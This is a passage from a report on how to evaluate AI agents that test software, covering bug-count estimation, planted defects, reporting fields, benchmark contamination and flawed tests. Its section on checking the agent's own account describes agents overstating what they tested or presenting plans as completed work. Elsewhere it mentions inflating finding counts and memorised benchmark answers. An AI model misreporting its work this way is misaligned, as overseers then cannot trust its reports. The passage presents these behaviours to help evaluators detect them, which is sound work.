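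The tester also has to recognise when two reports describe the same bug. If it doesn't, m will be too low and the estimated total too high. False alarms inflate the estimate too, since two testers seldom report the same one.

### Applying the method to BigSleep and Fuzzilli

BigSleep found 45 vulnerabilities in V8 and Fuzzilli found 37. Groß reports an overlap of 25% in the specific bugs, and roughly 60% in separate experiments on what the systems could find. He doesn't specify in his summary what the percentages are shares of, which makes a large difference. The table shows three possible readings of each percentage, with the number of shared vulnerabilities rounded to a whole number.

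| Overlap | As a share of | Shared | Estimated total | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | All vulnerabilities found by either system | 16 | 104 | 38 |
| 25% | BigSleep's 45 | 11 | 151 | 80 |
| 25% | Fuzzilli's 37 | 9 | 185 | 112 |
| 60% | All vulnerabilities found by either system | 31 | 54 | 3 |
| 60% | BigSleep's 45 | 27 | 62 | 7 |
| 60% | Fuzzilli's 37 | 22 | 76 | 16 |

The estimated total ranges from 54 to 185 vulnerabilities, and the number that both systems missed ranges from 3 (almost none) to 112 (most of them). Chance adds further uncertainty. Even if the systems really shared 16 vulnerabilities, the 95% confidence interval for the total would run from about 74 to 130.

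The figures based on 25% are probably too high, because that way of counting tends to underestimate the overlap. The figures based on 60% don't have this problem, but they apply a percentage from one set of vulnerabilities to another. Both systems also concentrate on newly added code, so neither total is an estimate for all of V8.

### When testers miss the same bugs

Benchmarks with a list of known bugs can show how well capture-recapture works. In the Open Source Security Foundation's *CRSBench Results*, a fuzzer found 80 of 304 known vulnerabilities and Claude Code with Opus 4.6 found 244, including 74 that the fuzzer also found. The formula gives an estimated total of 80 × 244 ÷ 74, or about 264. The tools found 250 between them, so a developer using this estimate would expect about 14 more, but there were actually 54.

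The estimate is too low because some vulnerabilities are easier to find than others. Claude Code found 93% of the vulnerabilities the fuzzer found, but only 80% of the full list. The formula applies the 93% rate to every vulnerability, although the fuzzer found mostly easy ones.

The GUITAR-Bench results show the same problem. Claude Code with Opus found 69 defects, the six agents in the simple harness together found 53, and 45 were on both lists. These counts give an estimated total of 81 defects, with about four missed, but the benchmark had 95 and the agents missed 18.

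Models trained on similar data may miss even more of the same bugs, and their results can't reveal a bug that all of them miss. In PROBE, another model seldom found a bug that every run of GPT-5.6 Luna had missed. *FuzzingBrain-Bench V1* (2026) had 13 challenges with confirmed vulnerabilities that none of its three models triggered.

Maintainers see some of this overlap too. *L'efficacité des LLMs pour la recherche de vulnérabilités* (Samuel, 2026) summarises a talk by Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable versions of Linux. He often receives very similar AI-written reports almost at the same time, and suspects that AI services pass one user's findings on to others. A simpler explanation is that many people give the same models the same code. Either way, several reports of the same bug shouldn't be counted as independent searches.

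Other results show very little overlap between models. *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the company Echo used Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3 to search three open-source projects. After removing duplicates and false alarms, Echo had 121 potential issues. Of these, 100 were each found by only one model, 20 by two models, and one by all three. SRLabs, a security consultancy, also found that four models together covered much more than any one of them.

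These findings don't contradict the evidence of shared blind spots. Three models may each find different bugs among those they are all able to find, and still all miss another kind of bug. Some of the disagreement in Echo's study was also about judgement. In one case, GLM-5.3 and Mythos reported an issue that GPT-5.6 Sol treated as documented behaviour.

An estimator by the statistician Anne Chao, which is among those that Liyanage and colleagues plan to test, extends the idea of overlap to more than two searches. With k searches, f₁ bugs that exactly one search found and f₂ bugs that exactly two found, it gives:

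- Missed bugs ≈ (k − 1)/k × f₁² ÷ (2 × f₂).

For Echo's results, this is 2/3 × 100² ÷ 40, or about 167 missed issues and a total of 288. But if half of the 100 issues that only one model reported were false alarms, the estimate falls to about 42 missed issues and a total of 113. Echo confirmed 31 of the 55 most serious issues at high severity. Some of the other 24 may be real but less serious, so the share of false alarms is unclear.

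A second search is more informative if it works differently from the first. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, shows how much this can matter in a related problem, counting an AI agent's actions from incomplete logs. Two of the logs lost records in the same outages. When Theodoro used only those two, the 95% interval contained the true number in 10 of 277 runs. When he added a record of what had changed by the end of the session, it contained the true number in 269. He had excluded another 23 runs because of technical problems, too few to explain the difference.

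For bugs, a fuzzer or a person might do the second search. The OpenSSF result shows that even this isn't always enough, but two runs of the same agent are likely to do worse.

### Using whole runs as the sample

An agent chooses each action based on what it has already seen. If it takes 300 actions without finding a bug, we can't use the rule of three to conclude that fewer than 1% of possible actions would expose one, because the agent may have spent most of its time in one menu.

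Whole runs are a better unit. If the agent starts each run from the beginning with no memory of the others, the runs are independent samples of what that agent does. But there are usually few of them. After four runs without a bug, the exact version of the rule puts the upper limit on the chance that a fifth run finds a bug at 1 − 0.05^(1/4) = 53%. It takes 29 runs without a bug to bring that limit below 10%.

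Good-Turing estimation also works with runs:

- New bugs in the next run ≈ bugs found in exactly one run ÷ number of runs.

Suppose four runs find 30 different bugs, 12 of them found by only one run each. On average, each run found three bugs that the others missed, so a fifth run should add about three more, or slightly fewer. A developer can compare that with the cost of another run.

These estimates apply only to what the same agent can find under the same conditions. If it never opens the administrator's page, repeating the run won't reveal the bugs there. Fuzzers have the same limitation. According to the Mozilla blog post that LWN's *Firefox* quotes, security researchers reason through the source code to find bugs that fuzzers can't. Claude Mythos Preview, which found 271 vulnerabilities in the browser, now does this too. A fuzzer's results would give little idea of how many such bugs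 there were.

### Discovery curves and when to stop

A discovery curve shows how many different bugs a tester has found, or how much code it has covered, as it uses more of its budget. The curve usually rises quickly and then flattens. In *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing*, Liyanage, Lee and colleagues (2024) consider stopping a fuzzer when its curve becomes flat enough, for example when the fuzzer covers fewer than 10 new branches in 15 minutes. They also study how well an engineer could predict that point.

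Such a rule can save a lot of computing time. Böhme wrote in 2018 that Google's fuzzing service gave each project about the same amount of time, although some runs stopped making progress after a few hours and others kept making progress for days.

For an AI agent, the curve should count distinct, valid bugs, since an agent can keep producing reports after it has stopped finding anything new. Even then, the curve may flatten only because the agent has run out of new things to try, while bugs remain. In GUITAR-Bench, coverage plateaued at similar levels for agents that had found very different numbers of defects.

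The developer can check by changing the tester, such as by starting a fresh run, beginning on a different page, or switching to another model. If the curve rises again, the flat part was due to the first tester's limits. For radare2, switching to a second scanner added 372 reports. If several quite different testers find nothing new, that is much better evidence that few findable bugs remain.

### Planting defects as a check

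Developers can also measure a tester's recall directly by planting defects in a copy of their program. Suppose they plant 20 defects, and an agent finds 12 of them along with 30 real bugs. Its recall on the planted defects is 60%. If it found the same share of the real bugs, the program has about 30 ÷ 0.6 = 50 real bugs, and the agent missed about 20 of them.

With only 20 planted defects, this estimate is rough. The 95% confidence interval for the agent's recall is about 36% to 81%, which puts the number of real bugs between 37 and 83. Planting more defects would narrow the range, but it could also change how the agent behaves. The models in *Beyond Single Bugs* found a smaller share of the vulnerabilities when a file had more of them, so it's safer to spread the planted defects across many files or several copies of the program.

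The larger problem is that planted defects may be easier to find than real ones. If the agent's recall was 60% on the planted defects but only 30% on the real ones, there would be 100 real bugs instead of 50. Developers can reduce this error by reintroducing bugs they fixed in the past. However, a model may have seen the fixes in training, and these are all bugs that somebody managed to find.

Planted defects are still useful when an agent reports no real bugs. If the agent found 19 of 20 planted defects, the developers have some reason to think that few real bugs of the same kinds remain, but if it found only 2, they can conclude almost nothing about the program from the lack of reported bugs.

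## What an evaluation report should record

If an AI agent tests an online shop and reports no problems with refunds, refunds may work. It's also possible that the agent never opened the refund page, opened it but found no order to refund, or refunded an order without noticing that the amount was wrong. A developer about to release the shop needs to know which of these happened, and can't tell from a list of bugs.

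A good report records what the agent exercised, how deeply it tested and how much effort it spent, so the reader can work out what it means when the agent found nothing in a particular place.

### Fourteen fields

The table lists the information this takes, with a wrong conclusion that readers could draw if a field is missing.

| Field | What to record | Wrong conclusion without it |
|---|---|---|
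| System and version | Exact build, settings and starting data | The results apply to the current release |
| Access | Source code, documents and accounts the agent could use | An ordinary user could have found the same bugs |
| Model, harness and prompts | Versions, settings, dates and full prompts | The better model won, when it had the better harness |
| Budget and stopping | Limits, amount used and why each run ended | The agent ran out of bugs, when it ran out of actions |
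| Runs and spread | The result of every run | One lucky run is typical |
| Coverage | Items exercised, and the full list they come from | "90% coverage" means 90% of the application |
| Areas not reached | Each area, with the reason | No reports about refunds means that refunds work |
| Depth | States tried and lengths of action sequences | Opening every page is a thorough test |
| Results by stage | Defects reached, triggered and reported | More time would help an agent that overlooks what it sees |
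| Validity and duplicates | The number of reports left after each check | Forty reports means forty bugs |
| Judge | Who or what decided, by which rules, and how often it was wrong | A small lead is real, when the judge's errors could explain it |
| Contamination | Dates of the bugs, their repairs and the training data | The agent discovered a bug, when it remembered the repair |
| Baseline | What a person or a simple tool found with the same access | Twelve bugs is a lot |
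| Cost | Model fees, computing and people's time | The agent was cheap, when people spent days on false alarms |

An evaluation report needs the date of each run as well as the model's name, because companies can change a commercial model without changing its name, as *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues, 2025) points out. The paper also cites research in which the formatting of a prompt alone shifted accuracy by up to 76 percentage points, so another team needs the exact prompts, not a description of them. A model may behave differently the next time even with the same prompt and the randomness setting at zero, which is one reason to report several runs.

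Coverage depends on the list of pages used to measure it. If an agent discovers 50 of an application's 100 pages and tests 45, it has covered 90% of the pages it discovered but 45% of all the pages. A list from the developers or the source code is safer than one the agent made.

Filtering out tests can change a metric's denominator without the reader noticing. Liang and colleagues recommend reporting how many tests the system attempted, how many could run, how many the researchers accepted and how many they kept. The share of tests that compile may be based on every attempt, while coverage and mutation scores are often based only on the tests left after filtering. Suppose one tool keeps 90 of its 100 tests and covers 70% of a program, and another keeps 20 of 100 and covers 75%. The second tool looks better on coverage alone, although 80 of its 100 tests were unusable.

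For complete test suites, Liang and colleagues suggest running the suite on several correct programs and several faulty ones and reporting the share of each that it rejects, much as VerifierBench does for verifiers. Someone has to establish which programs are correct, and mislabeled programs make these figures less reliable.

Outside a benchmark, filling in the results by stage usually takes planted defects.

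### A model report for an invented run

The shop, the agent and all the results in this example are invented. A one-line summary of the run would be "the agent found 12 bugs". A short report could look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | Fernhill Shop 4.2, build of November 16, 2026, with 200 products and 40 unshipped orders |
| Access | Browser, public manual, one customer account and one staff account. No source code or administrator account |
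| Agent | Model A, version of November 3, in harness B 2.1 with default settings. Full prompt attached |
| Budget | Four separate runs of up to 300 actions. Three reached the limit, and the agent ended the fourth after 212, stating that it had finished |
| Depth | Longest sequence: 14 actions, from creating an account to cancelling an order. No tests with two users at once or an expired card |
| Not reached | Administration, because the agent had no account for it. Refunds, because the agent never marked an order as shipped |
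| Reports | 41 in total, 27 without repeats. Of these, 12 were valid, 11 were false alarms and 4 are undecided. The developers already knew about 3 of the valid bugs |
| Severity | One serious bug (the shop charges a customer twice), 4 moderate and 7 minor |
| Spread | The runs found 6, 5, 7 and 4 valid bugs. Six bugs turned up in only one run |
| Planted defects | In four more runs on a copy with 20 planted defects, the agent reached 17, triggered 13 and reported 8 |
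| Judge | One developer tried to reproduce every report. A second checked 10 of the verdicts and agreed with 9 |
| Contamination | The code has never been public. The developers wrote the planted defects for this test |
| Baseline | A human tester with the same access found 9 valid bugs in six hours, including 4 that the agent found |
| Cost | $86 in model fees, 5 hours of preparation and 7 hours of checking reports |

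The coverage figures come from the log of the agent's actions and the developers' list of 80 functions. "Opened" means the function appeared on the screen, and "used" means the agent completed the action.

| Area | Functions | Opened | Used | Valid bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catalogue and search | 20 | 20 | 18 | 3 |
| Basket and checkout | 18 | 17 | 14 | 5 |
| Customer account | 16 | 14 | 9 | 3 |
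| Staff orders and refunds | 14 | 11 | 4 | 1 |
| Administration | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 80 | 62 | 45 | 12 |

"The agent found 12 bugs" doesn't show whether the agent tested the whole shop thoroughly and found almost everything, or tested only part of it. The longer report shows that the agent used only 45 of the 80 functions, and the lack of reports about refunds and administration is no evidence that they work. The agent found one bug in staff orders and five in checkout, but it used only 4 of the 14 staff functions, so that area may well have more bugs.

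A developer can also roughly estimate how many bugs remain. The agent found 40% of the planted defects. If it also found 40% of the real ones, the 12 it found imply a total of about 30 in the areas it could reach. The human tester found 9 bugs, including 4 that the agent also found, which gives a similar total of 12 × 9 ÷ 4 = 27. Together they found 17 different bugs, so perhaps 10 to 13 remain, although both estimates are based on very small numbers.

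The details also help with planning the next test. Six bugs turned up in only one of the four runs, so a fifth run under the same conditions would probably add one or two. Giving the agent an administrator account and some shipped orders would let it test parts of the shop it has never tested, which looks like a better use of the money. Fees are a small part of the cost, since people spent 12 hours on the test, or an hour for each valid bug.

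### Existing guidance

No published guidance that covers all of these fields has become standard for AI testers, but several documents cover some of them. ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Software and systems engineering* (2021), the international standard for test documentation, includes a template for a report at the end of testing. Jonathan Bach's *Session-Based Test Management* (2000) describes a one-page report for exploratory testing. Klees and colleagues (2018) give advice on evaluating fuzzers, and Baltes and colleagues give guidelines for research on language models in software engineering. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities.

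| Guidance | What to report | What a report on an AI tester would have to add |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC/IEEE | Testing performed, changes from the plan, obstacles, measures, remaining risks | Model, prompts and differences between runs |
| Bach | Mission, areas, use of time, bugs, open questions | The size of each area, and which reports proved valid |
| Klees and colleagues | Repeated runs, statistical tests, known bugs | Prompts, access and areas not reached |
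| Baltes and colleagues | Model version, settings, prompts and tools, and preferably logs and repeated runs | Areas not reached, depth and duplicate bugs |
| McCaslin and colleagues | Tasks, grading, uncertainty, baselines, evidence for the conclusions | Contamination, cost and what the agent exercised |

The ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119-3 template has separate headings for factors that blocked progress and for residual risks, meaning what could still go wrong after testing. Both would be useful when an AI agent couldn't log in or never opened a page. Organisations can adapt the template to their needs. The University of Edinburgh's *ISO 29119-3* slides summarise an example for teams that work in short cycles, where the team can release the software once it has finished the high-risk items and the product owner has accepted the remaining risks. The 2021 edition is still active, according to IEEE (2021).

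*Test Summary Report* (Fong, 2015), a template for California's state government projects, has similar headings but more detailed instructions. The test manager describes the depth and breadth of the testing, lists untested features, and explains why they were not tested. For each requirement, a table compares the number of tests with the number of possible tests. The number of possible tests needs care because it depends on how the team groups the possible inputs.

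**Session reports.** Bach's method divides exploratory testing into uninterrupted sessions of about 90 minutes, each with a mission. After each session, the tester fills in a sheet and discusses it with the test manager. The sheet records the areas tested, the bugs, any open questions, and how the tester divided the time between testing, investigating bugs and setting up. In Bach's example, a session on the View menu of a map program, the tester asks how to know which details should appear at each zoom level. This is an oracle problem, and a reader who sees the question knows not to treat the lack of bug reports about map details as evidence that the details are correct.

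These records also help a manager plan. James Bach gives the example of a team that can complete 200 sessions in four weeks. If the product has 25 areas and a new version comes out twice a week, the team can give each area one session per version. But the sheets measure effort, not coverage, so ten sessions on a small menu look the same as ten on a huge one. In 2019, Bach added a checklist for writing these reports to *SBTM*.

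Klees and colleagues examined 32 fuzzing papers and found problems in every evaluation. A fuzzer's results vary by chance between runs, so they recommended repeating each experiment and using a statistical test to check whether the difference between two fuzzers could be due to chance. They also recommended testing on programs with known bugs, because one bug can cause many crashes and inflate the bug count. In 2024, Schloegel and colleagues checked 150 newer papers and found that researchers still often ignored the advice on statistical tests. Some researchers had also obtained official vulnerability numbers for bugs of doubtful importance. Both problems apply equally to evaluations of AI agents.

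For AI evaluations, Baltes and colleagues require researchers to report the model version, the date, the settings they chose and all the prompts, and to discuss possible contamination. They only recommend repeating experiments, comparing the model with a traditional tool and publishing the logs. A study that runs one agent once could therefore still comply, though the researchers should justify that design.

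STREAM includes some useful items that are easy to forget. One is whether the evaluators decided in advance what result would show their conclusion to be wrong. For example, a team testing a shop could decide beforehand that it won't call the checkout well tested unless the agent finds at least 15 of 20 planted defects there. Another item covers notable disagreements about how to interpret the results. As McCaslin and colleagues emphasise, the standard concerns the quality of reporting, so an evaluation can meet all of it and still be a poor test.

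The US standards agency NIST has also drafted voluntary practices meant to make automated benchmark evaluations of language models valid, transparent and reproducible. The draft, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (AI 800-2), was open for comment until March 31, 2026. However, an automated benchmark needs an answer key, which a search for unknown bugs doesn't have. In a separate publication, AI 800-3, NIST analysed results for 22 models on three benchmarks and found that a more detailed statistical model often gave more precise estimates of uncertainty than current methods.

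Some of the newest guidance still does not cover agents. NAAIMES (2026), a best-practice document for AI evaluators, leaves them out because evaluating them raises further questions about reliability, harness design and the isolated environment the agent works in. It refers readers to AI 800-2 and other documents on these questions. It also does not cover how to interpret results.

Sion and April propose a report closer to what a developer needs before a release. It gives each requirement one of four statuses: verified, partially verified, violated or not verified. It also records which methods the tester used, how strong the evidence is and what the test didn't cover. In their example, the rule that users can read only their own documents is verified. The rule against duplicate payments is violated, because a retry after a timeout stored two transactions. Simultaneous retries on several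 servers are not verified, because the test environment couldn't reproduce them.

Sion and April give no overall score, because nobody knows how to combine such different kinds of evidence into one number. This seems sensible, since a high average could hide the duplicate payment. But they didn't produce these reports in their own experiment, so they have no evidence yet that the reports help developers make better decisions.

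### What published studies record

Liang and colleagues' survey covers 95 sources up to September 29, 2026. Its examples show that a short description of a method can often mislead, but it doesn't count how many studies report each field.

A common problem is that the model has indirect access to the code or its repair. A researcher may give a model only a written description of a function and call the method independent of the code. If another model wrote that description from faulty code, the description may contain the fault. In one study, the test generator saw requirements instead of the full code, but the researchers had worked out those requirements by comparing the buggy and repaired programs. This is a reasonable way to study oracles, but it would be misleading as evidence that the generator could find those bugs in new software, where nobody has the repair.

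Similar help can be hidden in training, as it was with PyTester. The main version of CURE, which trains a model to write both code and tests, uses no correct reference programs, but it does use correct tests to identify which of its programs are right.

A report should define even familiar terms. In most testing research, a false positive is a false alarm about correct behaviour. TOGBench, a benchmark for oracles, uses the term for a faulty program that passes the test, which is nearly the opposite. Its false-positive rate therefore can't be compared with that of a benchmark that uses the usual definition.

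Liang and colleagues state in their survey that they checked only the abstracts and basic details of most sources, used AI to help propose categories and write the text, and did not have a second person check the classifications independently. Their examples are good evidence that these problems exist, but not of how common they are.

Every evaluation that Zhao and colleagues reviewed used the code under test as the main input to the model. They think most researchers inherited this set-up from older tools. *Evaluating the effectiveness of class-level LLM-generated test suites in Python* (2026) describes mutation testing as rare and notes that earlier work that used it for Python tried only one prompt configuration.

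Baltes and colleagues cite an attempt to reproduce results from papers on language models at two leading software engineering conferences in 2024. Of the 85 papers studied, 18 used OpenAI models and supplied their code or data. Only five of those 18 packages were complete enough to run, and none fully reproduced the original results. The papers cover many uses of language models, not only testing. Some differences in results are unavoidable when a company has changed or withdrawn a model, but that doesn't explain why 13 packages were too incomplete to run.

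Researchers don't always discuss the weaknesses that remain, either. Another review that Baltes and colleagues cite examined 72 security and software engineering papers from 2023 and 2024. Every paper had at least one problem specific to language models, and the papers discussed only 15.7% of the problems the reviewers found.

### Cost and the burden on small teams

Repeating runs can be expensive. Five passes through TestSuiteBench would cost about $8,700 with Claude Opus 5, but about $25 with GPT-5.6 Luna. A team that can't afford to repeat every task could repeat a random sample of them to estimate how much the results vary.

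Writing the report takes time too. A colleague of Bach's worried that experienced testers would resent the paperwork, and Bach found that the method put a particularly heavy load on the test manager. But when his team tried dropping the time-consuming discussions after each session, the sheets became poor and the measurements meaningless.

Some of this is easier to record when the tester is an AI, because the harness can automatically save the version, settings, prompts, actions, cost and reason for stopping. People still have to judge the tester's reports and decide what the coverage list should contain. A small team testing its own product could probably leave out the human baseline and the formal contamination check, because it isn't trying to rank models. It would still need to record the version, the tester's access, the reason for stopping, the areas not reached and how many reports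 it rejected.

Baltes and colleagues take a similar view of research papers. They want reviewers to ask whether researchers made reasonable efforts, and not to reject a study for failing to do something impossible, such as reproducing the exact output of a commercial model.

### Unfixed vulnerabilities and leaked answers

A detailed report can help an attacker. If the invented shop's report included the steps for making the site charge a customer twice, anyone could try them before the developers fixed the flaw. Even a less detailed entry, such as "one critical flaw in the login page of version 4.2", shows attackers where to look.

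McCaslin and colleagues face the same difficulty with biological and chemical risks. They recommend leaving sensitive details out of the public report, giving them to an independent third party, and publishing a statement from that party. For software, the third party could reproduce the bugs and confirm their number and severity. The public report could give totals for the whole product and add the details once the bugs are fixed.

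Testers can also publish a cryptographic hash (a short code computed from a file) of each withheld bug report. When they later release the report, anyone can recompute the hash to check that the report hasn't changed. A matching hash shows that the report existed when the hash was published, but not that the bug was real, so it doesn't replace the independent check.

Researchers have a different reason to keep benchmarks secret. If they publish the planted defects, the descriptions may end up in later models' training data, and those models could then recognise the defects without testing anything. Baltes and colleagues recommend keeping some tasks private and adding canary strings to the rest. A canary string is a unique piece of text, and a model that outputs it shows a sign of having trained on the benchmark.

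This conflicts with another of their recommendations, to publish full logs. The log of a successful run shows where the defect is, how to trigger it and what the agent wrote about it, so it is practically an answer key. One solution is to publish complete logs for the public tasks and only totals for the private ones. Readers can then examine how the agent works, and a much higher score on the public tasks would suggest contamination. That comparison only works if the two sets are equally difficult, so it's best to divide the tasks at random.

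Private tasks can also leak during evaluation. Baltes and colleagues warn that material sent to a commercial model may end up in later training data. A report should therefore state whether the provider could keep the data and how many times researchers have used the private tasks.

### Checking the agent's own account

The coverage fields can be wrong if they are filled in by asking the agent what it tested, though this is the easiest method. An agent can write that it "tested the checkout thoroughly" when it only opened the payment page. It may have lost information about what it did early in a long run, or described its plan as if it had carried it out.

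Human accounts have the same weakness. Bach warns that a persuasive tester could mislead a manager about the work, and that honest testers can misunderstand the form. The time estimates on his own example sheet are 65, 25 and 20, which total more than 100 percent if they are percentages. His team's software ran about 80 checks on every sheet, such as whether a file the tester mentioned was in the right folder, and then adjusted the time figures to a common scale.

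For an AI agent, the harness should keep the log, and the agent shouldn't be able to edit it. Baltes and colleagues recommend recording every tool call in order, with its inputs and result. An evaluator can then compare the agent's account with the log:

1. Split the account into separate claims, such as "I cancelled an order".
2. Find the actions in the log that would support each claim.
3. Check that the actions succeeded. An agent may press "Cancel order" and get an error message.
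4. Calculate coverage from the log, and list any claims that it doesn't support.

A program can do much of this if the application has clear page addresses or records each action on its server. The comparison is harder when the agent works only from screenshots, because the position of a click doesn't identify the button. The evaluator then needs the screenshots from before and after the click.

A log can show that the agent opened an invoice and that the total was on the screen, but not that the agent compared the total with the prices. An explanation in the log helps show this only if it contains something specific, such as the correct sum. To find out whether the agent checks totals, the evaluator can plant a wrong one and see whether the agent reports it.

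## From testing scores to claims about general capability

Suppose a company reports that its old model found 40% of the planted defects in a web application and its new model finds 60%. The company concludes that the new model is more capable in general. That conclusion needs four premises:

1. The score measures skill at testing.
2. The gain comes from the model, and not from a better harness, a larger budget or answers that leaked into the training data.
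3. The tasks and the scoring stayed the same, so that 40% and 60% are points on one scale.
4. Models that get better at testing usually get better at other things too.

Whether a score measures testing skill depends mostly on how researchers calculate it. Coverage and the raw number of bug reports can both rise without better testing, so the number of planted defects an agent finds is stronger evidence. But an agent can raise even that number by reporting everything that looks slightly odd, so the company should also show that the share of reports that are valid hasn't fallen.

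### Harnesses, budgets and leaked answers

A new harness can produce a bigger gain than the company's 20 points. Claude Opus 5.5 found 42.1% of the defects in GUITAR-Bench with a simple harness and 72.6% with Claude Code.

The choice of harness also affects scores on SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked version of SWE-bench with 500 tasks. On the leaderboard in Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, GPT-5.5 solved 82.6% of the tasks in mini-SWE-agent, whose only tool is a command line, compared with 76.4% in Codex and 76.2% in Factory. It cost about twice as much per task in mini-SWE-agent as in Codex, so some of the gap between those two may come from the model doing more work per task.

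Evaluators change their harnesses too. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, upgraded its harness, test environments and token limits for this benchmark in February 2026. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, scores improved significantly when the organisation reran key models. Anyone who compared a January score with a March score could have mistaken the upgrade for progress in the models. Epoch's default graph now leaves out the older results.

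Researchers can deal with this problem by keeping the harness and the budget fixed. Vals AI ran nearly every model in mini-SWE-agent, where Claude Opus 4.5 solved 76.4% of the tasks at $1.05 each and Claude Opus 5 solved 97.0% at $1.29 each. Neither the harness nor the spending is likely to explain most of that gain.

Leaked answers are harder to rule out. OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 but stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026, citing leaks as one of its two reasons. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-5 questioned GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about each task for up to 15 turns to try to draw out what they had memorized. All three reproduced details of at least some tasks or repairs. Gemini quoted parts of one task's description and repair when given only the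 task's identifier.

Such knowledge can help a model pass. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, which involves the web framework Django, the hidden tests require a new parameter, `edit_only`, that the task description doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 recalled in its reasoning that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1.

OpenAI's questioning showed that models have memorized some answers, but it did not show how many points this adds to their scores. This memorization could also raise test-writing scores on SWT-Bench, which shares these tasks.

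### Tests that reject right answers and accept wrong ones

OpenAI's other reason was that the hidden tests are unreliable. It examined 138 tasks that an older model, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of these tasks.

In 35.5% of the 138 tasks, the tests were too narrow because they required one particular way of writing the solution. For example, the tests for a task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, import a function named `get_annotation`. The task description doesn't mention this name, so a correct solution that uses another name fails. In a further 18.8%, the tests checked behaviour that the description left out. One of these tasks comes from a change that fixed three bugs in the mathematics library SymPy. The description covers only one of the bugs, but the tests cover all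 three.

These flaws make scores too low. Other tests are so weak that they make scores too high. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) showed this by using GPT-4o to write additional tests, then running them on the developers' repair and on agents' repairs that had passed the original tests. When an agent's repair behaved differently from the developers' repair, two of the researchers examined the case by hand.

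One task concerns PolyFit, a curve-fitting function in the charting library seaborn. The function had to handle missing values, but the original test covers only rows where both x and y are missing. An agent from IBM wrote a repair that passes this test but stops with an error if only x is missing. GPT-4o's test caught the mistake.

Yu and colleagues also found that the program that reads the test results often misread them, for instance when one result ran over two lines. They corrected the program and applied both improvements to two versions of the benchmark.

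| | SWE-bench Lite | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong repairs that had passed | 176 | 169 |
| Caught by the new tests | 170 | 92 |
| Caught by reading the results correctly | 64 | 79 |
| Leaderboard places that changed | 18 of 44 | 11 of 45 |

In total, 345 wrong repairs had passed. Some were caught both ways, and by subtraction, 202 of the 345 were caught only by the new tests. The method can check only tasks that at least one agent appeared to solve, so other weak tests may remain. Professional developers had already screened SWE-bench Verified, which suggests that people find it hard to notice what a test leaves out.

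The effect on individual scores was small. The leading agent on SWE-bench Verified, from Amazon, fell from 55.0% to 53.6%, and the runner-up, devlo, fell from 54.2% to the same 53.6%. Drops of this size can change which agent ranks first, but they are too small to explain the rise to 97% since then.

By September 1, 2026, Claude Opus 5 had reached 97.0%, DeepSeek V4 Pro 96.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol 96.2%. The gap between Opus 5 and Sol is four tasks. Vals AI has since stopped running the benchmark on new models because the scores are saturated, meaning too close to the maximum to separate the best models.

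These scores are hard to reconcile with OpenAI's audit. Opus 5 failed 15 of the 500 tasks. If about 82 tasks have serious flaws, it must have passed at least 67 of them, although OpenAI considers such tasks extremely difficult or impossible to solve. Opus 5 may have memorized some of the answers, or it may have become good at guessing what hidden tests will check. OpenAI may also have been too pessimistic, since a task with a strict test can still have an obvious solution that passes. The score alone can't show how much each contributed.

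Stronger AI-written tests can change how much progress researchers measure in coding. Suppose a company's model scored 80% on a benchmark last year, and its new model scores 81% on a version with stronger tests. The gain looks like one point, but if the old model would have scored only 74% on the stronger tests, the gain is seven points. The company has to run both models on the same tests to find out.

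GPT-4o is a 2024 model, and the extra tests cost only about $1.60 per task. A current model could probably find more wrong repairs for a similar price. Finding them matters for more than leaderboards, because OpenAI describes tracking these coding abilities as an important part of its Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks.

### Luu's first experiment: GPT-5.6 Sol

If testing skill rises with general ability, a model that builds better software should usually also test better. In *How well do agents use test/verification techniques?* (2026), the programmer Dan Luu describes how agents tested their own work while building a program. Luu asked GPT-5.6 Sol agents in Codex to implement Zstd, a data compression format, from its public specification, and they wrote the program in Rust.

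Luu tried 26 versions of the prompt. One gave no advice about testing, and most of the others added a short instruction such as "Use property-based testing". He also tried four skills, which are files of longer instructions that an agent can open. He ran each of the 30 variants 80 times at medium reasoning effort and 80 times at a higher setting, for about 4,800 runs in total. A run succeeded only if the program passed every test that Luu had hidden from the agent.

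On average, 63% of runs succeeded at medium effort, for $3.50 each, and 77% at the higher setting, for $5.50. The prompt without testing advice did well above average. Whatever the prompt asked for, agents often wrote ordinary unit tests and used the named technique only superficially.

| Instruction | What the agents did in 160 runs |
|---|---|
| Fuzzing | Mostly sent random bytes, which the program rejected as invalid. Ten runs generated structured inputs, and about five of those found real bugs |
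| QuickCheck, a property-based testing library | Used it in every run, but checked only one property in 63 |
| Differential testing, which compares two implementations | Made some kind of comparison in 135 runs, but never built two complete implementations, and often wrote the same mistake twice |
| Test-driven development, which puts tests before code | Wrote about twice as many tests, but scored below average |
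| Mutation testing | Rarely did any |
| Verus, a tool for proving that code is correct | Proved simple facts unrelated to the likely bugs, and sometimes only restated their assumptions |

Many of the tests could not have caught the agents' mistakes. One part of Zstd splits data into four streams, and agents often tested it with four identical streams. Such a test passes even if the program mixes up the streams. Zstd also reads some data in the reverse of the order it was written. Agents recognised that this was risky, but some tested it with data that reads the same in both directions.

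Luu warns against taking the ranking of the techniques seriously, because it mostly compares different ways of using tools badly. The ranking also depends partly on chance, since with 80 runs and a success rate of 77%, the margin of error is about nine percentage points either way. A joke prompt, "Make no mistakes", scored slightly higher than the prompt without advice.

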